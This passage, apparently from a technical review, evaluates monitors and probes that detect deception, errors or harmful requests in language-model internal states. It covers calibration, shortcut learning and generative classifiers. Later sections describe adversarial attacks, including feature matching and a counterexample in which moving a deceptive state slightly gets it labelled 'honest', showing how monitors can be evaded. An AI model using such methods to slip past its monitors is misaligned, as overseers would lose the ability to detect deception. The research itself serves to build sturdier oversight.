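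The measured calibration of linear probes ranges from excellent to very poor. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), two kinds of probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.010 or less on each of four types of text. The worst figures are in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026), where probes on four language models predicted whether the answer to a medical exam question was right.

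Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question and answer in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet English. The probes were trained on the textbook style. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.341 over the 16 combinations of model and style. Changes of style cannot fully explain this error, because the ECE was at least 0.19 in every combination, including those with textbook prose. Overfitting probably contributed, since each probe had only 800 training examples for states of up to 4,096 numbers.

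Mishra and colleagues then tried two corrections. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, reduced the average ECE to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it has more parameters and overfitted. The probes may be better calibrated after Platt scaling than 0.135 suggests, because the final test used ten bins and only about 100 states per combination. With so few states, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1 if its predictions were spread evenly over the bins.

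*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls temperature scaling standard and highly effective, but a correction fitted on one kind of data may fail on another. Suppose that in a new kind of conversation every toy state moves up by 1, so that honest states centre on 0 and deceptive ones on +2. The probe still outputs log-odds of 2*a*, but the correct log-odds are now 2*a* − 2, and temperature scaling cannot correct this because it only divides the log-odds by a constant. The AUROC within the new conversations is still 0.92, but a cut-off at 0 now flags 50% of honest states instead of 16%.

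Mishra and colleagues' probes had this kind of problem. Their AUROC was on average only about 0.10 lower in the other three styles than in textbook prose. But for one of the models, the best cut-off (the one with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate) ranged from 0.04 in one style to 1.00 in another. A developer who set the cut-off on one style could miss most errors in another or flag nearly everything.

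### One cut-off for every conversation

A conversation's topic, length or tone can shift a monitor's scores. If the shift affects two labels or two states from the same conversation equally, it doesn't change how the monitor ranks them. But if the monitor uses one cut-off for all conversations, an honest state from a high-scoring conversation can set off an alarm while a deceptive state from a low-scoring one does not.

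The table shows the effect in the toy example if each conversation moves all its states by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0. The last column uses a single cut-off that gives a 5% false-positive rate overall.

| Standard deviation of the shift | AUROC within a conversation | AUROC across conversations | Deceptive states caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 64% |
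| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 41% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 16% |

Denamganaï's test of near-miss accounts measured only the ranking within each conversation, which amounts to allowing a different cut-off for every conversation. Denamganaï points out that a deployed monitor must use the same cut-off for all conversations, and that pooling their scores would show whether a single cut-off works. Denamganaï leaves calibration to future work. The reconstructor's modest gains on near-misses therefore came on an easier task than deployment.

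Reconstruction errors are especially prone to such shifts because they depend on everything in the state. In the earlier example of a state with 1,000 numbers, the error under "deceptive" would have an AUROC of only 0.53 by itself, because nearly all of its variation comes from the 999 irrelevant numbers. Subtracting that error from the error under "honest" brings the AUROC back to 0.92.

A developer should therefore put the cut-off on the difference between two labels' scores, not on the score of one. That difference may still shift somewhat with the topic. If a reconstructor's predicted states for "deceptive" and "honest" also differ in a direction related to cooking, conversations about cooking will score higher or lower than others whether or not the model is deceptive. A probe has the same weakness if its weights pick up the topic.

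To find such shifts, a developer can apply the same cut-off to ordinary conversations of many kinds and compare the false-positive rates. If the rates differ, the developer could set a separate cut-off for each kind, provided the monitor can tell the kinds apart and there are enough labelled examples of each. Subtracting a conversation's average score from the score of each of its states would remove the shift without labels. But it would also hide a model that deceives from the first message to the last, because its high scores would raise the average.

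## Shortcuts and changes in the data

Setting a separate cut-off for each kind of conversation helps only if the monitor's score depends on the right property. The score may instead depend on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, when researchers produce deceptive states by telling a model to deceive, a probe could learn to detect the instruction and miss a model that deceives without being told to.

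### Why a probe can stop at the shortcut

Training adjusts a probe in proportion to its remaining errors. If a state's true label is *y* (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest) and the probe's predicted probability of deception is *p*, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the log-odds is *p* − *y*. Suppose the instruction appears in 95% of deceptive training conversations and 5% of honest ones. The probe can then assign a probability of 0.95 to most deceptive states by detecting the instruction alone, which shrinks their derivatives to −0.05.

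The exceptions still have large derivatives, but a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few of them from whatever else is unusual about their states. The loss is then close to zero, so further training changes the probe little, even though it has not learned to detect deception.

A generative fit of a Gaussian with variance 1 continues until the mean μ matches the average state in every direction, including those that carry information about deception. This is because the derivative of log p(a|c) with respect to μ is *a* − μ, which averages to zero only when μ equals the average state.

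A generative monitor learns both the shortcut and the intended feature, but it doesn't necessarily rely on the intended one. Bayes' rule combines all the evidence, and a shortcut that predicts the label well in training can still outweigh the rest.

### Generative classifiers on five benchmarks

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested the idea on four image datasets and one text dataset:

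- Waterbirds has water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds.
- In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men.
- Camelyon has tissue slides from three hospitals for training and a fourth for testing.
- FMoW has satellite images, and the test covers a different period and the worst region.
- CivilComments has online comments to classify as toxic or not, including comments about various demographic groups.

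The image classifier was a diffusion model that took the class as input, and it predicted the class with the lowest denoising error. The text classifier was a small language model trained with a class token in place of the usual start marker. The score for a class was the sum of the log-probabilities of all the words that followed its token.

They trained every classifier from scratch. They chose all settings on data that resembled the training set, because a developer rarely knows in advance how deployment will differ. The table gives accuracy on that kind of data and then accuracy under the shift, which is measured on the worst group for every dataset except Camelyon. "Best alternative" is the best of three discriminative methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

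| Dataset | Ordinary: standard | Ordinary: generative | Shifted: standard | Shifted: best alternative | Shifted: generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

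The generative classifier did best under the shift on all five datasets, but some of its leads were small. On CelebA, a discriminative network came within half a point of it when blond and non-blond people were sampled equally often. On CivilComments, the generative classifier scored 8 points higher than standard training in the worst group but made more than twice as many errors on ordinary comments.

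Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better under a shift too. To check whether this explained the generative classifier's advantage under the shift, Li and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds of classifier followed the same trend, so the generative classifier's advantage was about what would be expected from its ordinary accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, it did better under the shift than the trend would suggest. The Camelyon results were too noisy to tell.

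The Waterbirds lead also comes partly from pretraining. The diffusion model worked on images compressed by an encoder that had been trained on other images. When a simple compression fitted only to Waterbirds replaced that encoder, worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%, still far above 32.2%. On Camelyon, the same change raised accuracy to 93.8%.

### Why the label has to come first

To check the explanation, the researchers measured the size of the gradient from each comment in CivilComments, which indicates how strongly the comment affected training. In the discriminative classifier, the gradients for the majority group soon fell almost to zero, while those for the minority group, toxic comments about Black people, started high and then decayed. In the generative classifier, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and these rose slightly. This fits the explanation but does not prove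 it, since a model of the text can always improve its prediction of some word, whether or not that word is relevant to toxicity.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers moved the class token to the end of each comment, so the same network learned to predict the words without the label and then the label from the words. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, almost the same as the 35.7% it reached when it learned only to predict the label. With the class token first, it reached 61.4%.

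Modelling the input helped only when the network modelled it separately for each label. If the same holds for internal states, probes on Luo and colleagues' unlabelled network may learn shortcuts as easily as other probes do.

### When discriminant analysis wins and loses

Li and colleagues also compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, the Gaussian classifier with a shared covariance, on simulated data. The label *y* is −1 or +1, and each input has three parts:

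- a core feature, drawn from a bell curve with mean *y* and standard deviation σ = 0.15;
- a shortcut, equal to *y* · *B* in 90% of cases and −*y* · *B* in the rest;
- 1,024 numbers of pure noise with variance 0.36.

The core feature alone is enough to classify nearly every input correctly. Discriminant analysis and logistic regression had similar overall accuracy, but discriminant analysis did much better on inputs where the shortcut contradicts the label. It gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression still gave it substantial weight until trained on thousands.

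The noise makes logistic regression more likely to use the shortcut. Each input's noise vector has a length of about 19, so noise weights with a total length of only 0.05 can raise that input's score by 1 while barely affecting the others. Raising the score by 1 with the core feature takes a weight of 1. Logistic regression can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most cases and memorising the exceptions. Li and colleagues used no penalty on the weights, but a heavy penalty would not solve the problem, because it pushes the weights towards the difference in means, which is 2 for the core feature and, if *B* is 1, 1.6 for the shortcut.

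Discriminant analysis also starts from the difference in means but divides it by the variance within each label. The core feature gets a weight of 2 / 0.0225, or 89, and the shortcut gets 1.6 / 0.36, or 4.4. Dividing by the variance therefore protects against the shortcut. A difference-in-means probe omits this step, so it would get only 91% of the contradictory cases right, even with perfectly estimated means.

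When the researchers raised σ to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both overall and on the contradictory cases. Its weights were 5.6 for the other feature and 4.4 for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight was twice the correct log-odds value of log 9, or 2.2, because discriminant analysis treats a feature with two possible values as if it followed a bell curve.

The table shows what each method would achieve on contradictory cases with unlimited data and *B* = 1. The last row adds a case in which the shortcut almost always holds.

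| σ of the core feature | Shortcut agrees with the label | Discriminant analysis | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 63% | 84% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |

With enough data, logistic regression does at least as well as discriminant analysis in every row, so discriminant analysis has an advantage only when data is scarce, as it often is for monitors.

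The last row shows a risk, though, because discriminant analysis gives the most weight to features that barely vary within a label. If nearly every deceptive training conversation contains the same instruction, the trace of that instruction in the state may vary less than the trace of deception, and so get more weight.

Li and colleagues compared discriminant analysis and logistic regression across many combinations of shortcut size and noise, using 32 training examples. When the noise was strong, discriminant analysis did better both in overall accuracy and under the shift. Logistic regression did better on both measures when the noise was weak. In between, logistic regression had better overall accuracy and discriminant analysis did better under the shift, as happened on CelebA and CivilComments.

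### A diffusion classifier that relies on the background

Results on ASOB-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark, are less favourable. Fathi and colleagues compared their Stable Diffusion 2 classifier with the discriminative OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder. They tested whether each model attaches an attribute to the right object, whether large objects distract it, and how much it depends on the background.

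| Test | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Naming the colour of one of two fruits** | | |
| Right colour | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| The other fruit's colour | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| **Rejecting a caption with one wrong object** | | |
| The largest object is wrong | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| A smaller object is wrong | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| **Recognising an object** | | |
| Original background | 91.4% | 97.5% |
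| Background with altered colours | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Background with altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| No background | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier confused the two objects' attributes less often than OpenCLIP in all seven categories tested, and it picked the right attribute more often in five of them. Materials were the clearest exception. The diffusion classifier chose the other object's material less often than OpenCLIP (15.6% against 44.5%), but it also chose the right material less often (7.9% against 25.9%), so it was mostly failing to recognise materials.

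In the second test, the true caption named the largest object first when the false caption replaced that object, and last when the false caption replaced a smaller one. The drop in accuracy could therefore reflect word order as well as size. To separate the two, Fathi and colleagues ran the diffusion model with each caption and mapped the reconstruction error across the image. The distribution of error hardly changed when the largest object moved from first to last in the caption, so they attribute the drop to size.

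The maps also suggest that an object's size can affect which caption is chosen. The error was correctly concentrated on the small object that the false caption misdescribed, but a large fork elsewhere in the image contributed more error in total because of its area. As with the irrelevant numbers in a state, the fork's error affects the choice only if it differs between the two captions. Suppose the true caption reduces the error on a small object by 1 per pixel over 100 pixels, but happens to raise the error on the fork by 0.05 per pixel over 2,000 pixels. The two effects then cancel.

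Backgrounds also have an advantage because of their area. The error on the object was about 0.4 to 0.5 times the error on the background in ordinary images, and 0.25 to 0.35 times in images with altered background colours or texture. The newer Stable Diffusion 3 had similar weaknesses. Its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 26.7% when the background's texture changed.

### Why the two studies disagree

The generative classifiers learned their labels differently. Li and colleagues trained theirs on labelled examples of the task, including some exceptions to the shortcut, so it could learn which features go most consistently with each class. Stable Diffusion learned from captions written for other purposes. If most pictures captioned "a cow" show grass, the model learns to associate the caption with grass, and nothing in its training indicates that only the animal matters.

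The discriminative classifiers differ even more. Li and colleagues' networks were trained only on the data with the shortcut, while OpenCLIP was trained on a vast collection of images in which any one shortcut holds less often. The exception was a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Pretraining helped on CelebA but closed little of the gap. However, ImageNet is far smaller and less varied than OpenCLIP's training data.

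OpenCLIP was also more accurate to begin with, which affects the comparison of backgrounds. Altered colours and textures lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by only 6 to 7. But the diffusion classifier's error rate roughly tripled, and OpenCLIP's grew by a factor of three to four. Removing the background is better evidence of a real difference, since it more than doubled the diffusion classifier's error rate and barely changed OpenCLIP's.

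The shifts also differed. Waterbirds changes how often familiar birds and backgrounds appear together, but a bird on an empty canvas is a new kind of image. A model of whole images may predict such an image poorly under every label. A large background does not by itself make the generative classifier fail, since the background also fills most of each Waterbirds image, and the classifier did well there.

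A Gaussian or diffusion model trained on labelled internal states resembles Li and colleagues' classifiers. UniSteer and activation reconstructors are closer to Stable Diffusion, because they learn from general descriptions. For them, the topic of a conversation could be a shortcut, as the background can be in an image. The favourable results on the five benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for monitors that accept any label as text.

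### Probes that learn the wording

The strongest evidence that probes learn shortcuts comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using the last token's state in the final layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each training set combined harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset with harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the range of results across the seven models.

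| Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Harmless Dolly prompts accepted | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

On the unfamiliar harmful requests, accuracy dropped by 56 to 99 points. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.4% of the AdvBench attacks, so it did worse than chance at that cut-off. A badly placed cut-off could cause such a drop in accuracy even if a probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, but it would not make that probe flag harmless prompts more often than attacks. A likely reason for the drop is that the harmful training prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands.

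Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in several datasets with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as safe. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

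The rewritten prompts are an imperfect test because a language model might still infer the original meaning. The instructions to GPT-4o asked for similar-sounding substitutes and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Even so, the recovery after rephrasing is good evidence that sentence form mattered. The models also had information about harm. When asked directly, three of them correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets.

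Wang and colleagues also found that naive Bayes on short word sequences was usually over 95% accurate on the familiar datasets. This shows that the wording was enough to solve the task, but not that the probes used it. Naive Bayes is generative, so using a generative classifier would not necessarily have avoided cues in the wording.

Shortcuts were especially easy to learn because all the harmful training prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so any difference between the two datasets predicted the label. Training on more varied data reduces this problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets at a time and tested them on a 29th. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on data like its training data.

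Harder training examples also help. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text.

Deception probes have a similar problem. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.71 on reports about insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then used labelled examples of the new task to find the few directions in the model's state that transferred best, and retrained the probe on the role-play data using only those directions. The AUROC rose to 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on sandbagging. The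 role-play data therefore contained a usable signal, but the original probe had mixed it with features specific to role-play.

### Gaussian monitors on unfamiliar data

The closest comparison on internal states is *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* by Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026). They trained monitors on TriviaQA questions to detect whether a model's answer was correct, then tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA.

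They also removed one family of shortcuts. After each answer they added the word "True" or "False", and the monitor had to classify that word as right or wrong. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with each label, so features such as answer length could not predict the label.

The table gives AUROC, and "n.s." marks results that were not significantly better than chance. The two middle columns are the Gaussian monitors.

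| Model and test | Logistic regression | Discriminant analysis | Difference in means | Multilayer probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, HaluEval | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.616 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PopQA | n.s. | 0.558 | n.s. | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEval | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.597 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.649 | 0.661 | 0.589 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HaluEval | 0.612 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.678 |
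| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.672 | 0.573 |

Discriminant analysis beat logistic regression in five of the six tests, but it was already 0.03 to 0.04 ahead on TriviaQA validation data and its lead was mostly smaller on the new datasets, so this is not evidence of extra robustness. The lead on TriviaQA is surprising, because Bhandari and colleagues had at least 280 training examples for every number in a state, and logistic regression usually does well with that much data. A more flexible discriminative probe did best in five of the six tests.

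Other comparisons rank the methods differently. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared how well the same three linear methods transferred between kinds of truth, such as logical and ethical, and chose logistic regression. In an earlier comparison on Llama 2, *How well do truth probes generalise*, discriminant analysis did better than difference in means on data like its training data and worse on other data. That comparison used only 400 training questions, far too few to estimate the covariance of states with 5,120 dimensions.

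The choice of training data mattered more in Ying and colleagues' experiments. Logistic regression trained on simpler kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on cases where a model gave a false answer to agree with the user. Training on all the kinds together gave a high AUROC on each.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have trained a neural generative monitor and a probe on the same internal states that contain a known shortcut, though such a test would not be hard to design. Shi and colleagues tested UniSteer on familiar kinds of questions.

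Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a suitable shortcut is whether a request is a question or a command. Of 2,000 training requests, 900 could be harmful questions, 900 harmless commands, 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless questions. The shortcut would then agree with the label 90% of the time, as in the simulation. A test set with 1,000 requests of each of the four kinds would measure accuracy on each kind to within about 3 percentage points.

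The researchers would run the monitored model once and train every monitor on the same states. The monitors should include regularised logistic regression, a multilayer probe, discriminant analysis with shrinkage, and a flow-matching network that takes the label as input. The network should use the average velocity error with shared noise rather than UniSteer's round trip, which could fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, the researchers should choose settings and cut-offs on data with the same 90% agreement. They should also plot worst-group accuracy against ordinary accuracy to separate robustness from a better fit.

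Repeating the test with 99% and 100% agreement would show how many exceptions each monitor needs. At 100%, the label fits "harmful" and "question" equally well in the training data, so neither kind of monitor could learn which one it means from those states alone. A text-conditioned monitor like UniSteer might still distinguish the two if it has learned from other data which states go with the word "harmful".

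## Resistance to adversarial inputs

Shortcuts make monitors fail by accident, but people may also search for inputs that make them fail. Researchers have studied these attacks mostly on image classifiers, where generative classifiers have a mixed record. Better attacks broke several early designs, and the best recent result comes from its designers' own tests.

### How researchers attack a classifier

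An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A norm measures the size of the change, and a norm bound is the largest size the attacker may use. The most common bound limits the change to each colour value in the image. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker change each one by up to 8. Another common bound limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Either bound has to be small enough that a picture of a cat still shows a cat.

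Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 3,072 numbers and gives each number a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing every number by 8/255 in the worst direction shifts the log-odds by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or 4.8. This would lower a log-odds of 4 (a probability of 98%) to −0.8 (31%).

To find the worst direction, attackers usually follow the gradient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the standard method, projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

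xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Here *L* is a loss that is high when the classifier gets the true label *y* wrong, α is the step size, and Proj moves the result back inside the norm bound.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. A classifier can have high robust accuracy against a weak attack and still fail completely against a stronger one, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works.

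### The off-manifold hypothesis

Natural images fill only a tiny region, called the data manifold, of the space of possible pixel values. The off-manifold hypothesis holds that adversarial examples lie outside this region. If so, a density model could flag an altered image as unusual. It could also still label the image correctly, because a small change to a picture of a cat should not make it fit the model's distribution of dog images better than its distribution of cat images.

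Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) argue in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that attacks on a generative classifier with perfect densities would be detectable. If the classifier labels an altered image of a cat "dog", either the image has become ambiguous or its density under "dog" is much lower than that of real dog images. A check for unusual class probabilities would catch the first case, and a cut-off on the density would catch the second.

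The argument depends on how accurate the densities are. Linear discriminant analysis is also generative, but it chooses between two labels with one weighted sum, so the attack described above for the linear classifier works equally well against it.

### Digits, then photographs

The first striking success came in 2018, when Schott, Rauber and colleagues built a generative classifier for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier uses analysis by synthesis. For each of the ten digits, it searches for the hidden code from which a generative network can best rebuild the image, then picks the digit with the best score. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) credit this classifier with the best robust accuracy on MNIST at the time and call it an existence proof that generative classifiers can be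 very robust. But the classifier needed thousands of random codes and tens of optimisation steps for every pair of image and label, and nobody had shown that it worked beyond MNIST.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma designed a faster relative, the deep Bayes classifier. For each candidate label *c*, an encoder network reads the image *x* and the label and proposes ten hidden codes *z*ₖ. The score is

log p(x, c) ≈ log [ (1/10) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, c) / q(zₖ | x, c) ]

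where *q* is the probability with which the encoder proposes a code. Dividing by *q* corrects for the encoder's preference for some codes over others.

Their classifiers usually withstood attacks better than discriminative ones did, but not always well. On MNIST, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best version was 31% accurate under projected gradient descent and only 5% accurate under a variant with momentum. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, two of the fully generative versions did not reach 50% accuracy across the ten classes even without an attack, so the researchers tested robustness on just two classes, airplanes and frogs.

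Li and colleagues handled all ten classes by fitting the generative classifier to the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network, instead of to pixels. This is the closest design in the image literature to a generative monitor of internal states. The classifier reached about 90% accuracy on unaltered images and resisted attacks much better than VGG16 did. It was more robust when it used features from a middle layer than from a later one.

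### What better attacks found

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced some form of adaptive attack, and circumvented every one. The thirteen included Deep Bayes but not Schott and colleagues' classifier, and the team left testing the same attacks on that classifier as an exercise for readers.

The first attack repeatedly added random changes to the images, which brought accuracy on MNIST below 50% after a few thousand tries. It worked because the classifier's random codes made it mislabel even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

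Four terms make up each label's score. Three of them, including the error in rebuilding the image, hardly differed between labels, so the choice of label depended almost entirely on the fourth, a small network that predicted the label from the hidden code. An attack on that term alone, averaged over 100 codes, reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The version they attacked rebuilds the image from the code without using the label, so its decisions rested mostly on a discriminative part. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this design than against comparing densities in general. Li and colleagues had found that attacks without gradients did worse than attacks with them, and concluded that the classifier was probably not just hiding its gradients. This check was reasonable but misleading, because their gradient attacks had targeted all four terms at once, which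 made the loss hard to optimise.

Another attack is more worrying for monitors, because it doesn't depend on how the classifier works. If Φ(x) stands for the VGG16 features of an image, the attacker takes an ordinary image *x*ₜ from another class and alters *x* to minimise

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(xₜ)‖²

An attacker can alter an image so that it still looks like the original to a person, but its features match those of another class. Images altered this way fooled both the classifier and its detector every time. Any monitor that uses only those features would fail in the same way, however accurate its density estimates.

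### Why a good density model can miss an attack

Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect density model is not guaranteed to detect an attack. To illustrate their counterexample with numbers, suppose states have 4,096 dimensions and 99.9% of deceptive states lie in a thin shell, at a distance between 1 and 1.01 from a centre. The other 0.1% lie closer to the centre than the shell, as does one in a million honest states. The remaining honest states lie much further out.

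A monitor models the honest states perfectly but models the deceptive ones as spread evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. This is almost right, because in so many dimensions the shell contains all but about two parts in 10¹⁸ of the ball's volume. The model's log-density is only about 0.016 too low on average.

Inside the shell, the true odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of "deceptive", but the monitor puts them at about 500 billion to 1 in favour of "honest". An attacker can get almost any deceptive state labelled "honest" by moving it inwards by at most 0.01. This also raises the state's density under the model, so a check for low density would miss the change. A typicality test, which flags high densities too, would catch this particular attack with false alarms on only 0.05% of ordinary states. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee, but some checks can still be useful.

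Experiments with flow models explain why the success of generative classifiers on MNIST did not carry over to photographs. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most 3.3 bits in describing it, while the whole image takes thousands. Training for density alone therefore does little to make a model learn the classes, and it produced only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to about 84%.

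Even then, an image with the wrong label did not look unusual. An advantage of 20 bits makes the right class 99.999% probable, but the densities of ordinary images vary by far more than that. Monitors have the same problem, since most of a model's internal state also depends on things other than the label.

Fetaya and colleagues adapted two attacks to fool both the density check and the classifier. The gradient-based attack succeeded on only 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and on no MNIST image.

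The difference comes from the densities of inputs that lie between classes. When the researchers blended pairs of MNIST digits, the blends had low density, and only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the cut-off throughout the blend. When they blended pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, every blend passed, although the same cut-off rejected 21% of real photographs. When they placed the MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds, the classifier was still 98% accurate, but the densities behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. The cause was therefore the amount of variation unrelated to the label, not the difficulty of the classification.

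An attacker can also target the density itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) reports successful attacks on the likelihood scores of two popular flow models.

### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) revived the idea with diffusion models in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. An ordinary diffusion classifier, which picks the label with the lowest noise-prediction error, classified only 35.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under adversarial changes bounded by 8/255. In theory it could reach 100% if the network had the lowest possible error on both the training and test images. Such a network would in effect have memorised the test images, so an altered image would still lie closest to its own original.

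The researchers found that the real network's prediction error on adversarial examples was far above the ideal. They therefore added a step that moves the image to a region of higher density before classifying it:

1. Pick a random noise level and noise vector, and compute the network's noise-prediction error on the image without giving it a label.
2. Change the image slightly in the direction that lowers this error, keeping every number within 8/255 of its starting value.
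3. Repeat for a total of five steps, with new noise each time.
4. Classify the resulting image with the diffusion classifier.

The first three steps approximately maximise the image's likelihood, because a low error without a label means a high lower bound on log p(x). These steps can't use the true label because the image hasn't been classified yet. The limit of 8/255 is a compromise, because a smaller limit may not let the steps undo the attacker's change and a larger one may let them turn the image into another class.

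The main version also uses a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten labels at once. This reduces the time per image from about 10 seconds to 1.4.

The table gives accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training means training an ordinary classifier on attacked images, here with perturbations bounded by 8/255. Purification adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The last column gives accuracy under an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values.

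| Classifier | No attack | Each number within 8/255 | Total length within 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Purification | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% |
| Score-based likelihood classifier | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Likelihood step, then ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
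| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

The Robust Diffusion Classifier's 75.67% accuracy at 8/255 was 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained model of the time. With 512 images, each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the lead is modest. The larger advantage is against attacks that the adversarially trained models were not trained on. However, shifting pixels barely changed the accuracy of any of the three classifiers in the last rows, and did not change the plain diffusion classifier's at all. That could reflect either real robustness or an attack poorly suited to these classifiers.

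### How noise can hide the gradient

Random noise complicates all of these tests. If a classifier draws new noise each time it runs, the attacker's gradient changes too, and the attack may fail only because its steps point in nearly random directions. Suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the noise adds an error of 0.1 in each of 3,072 directions. A single noisy gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the true one. Averaging over 100 draws raises this to 0.87.

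This averaging, called expectation over transformation, is the standard remedy:

∇ E[f(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(x)

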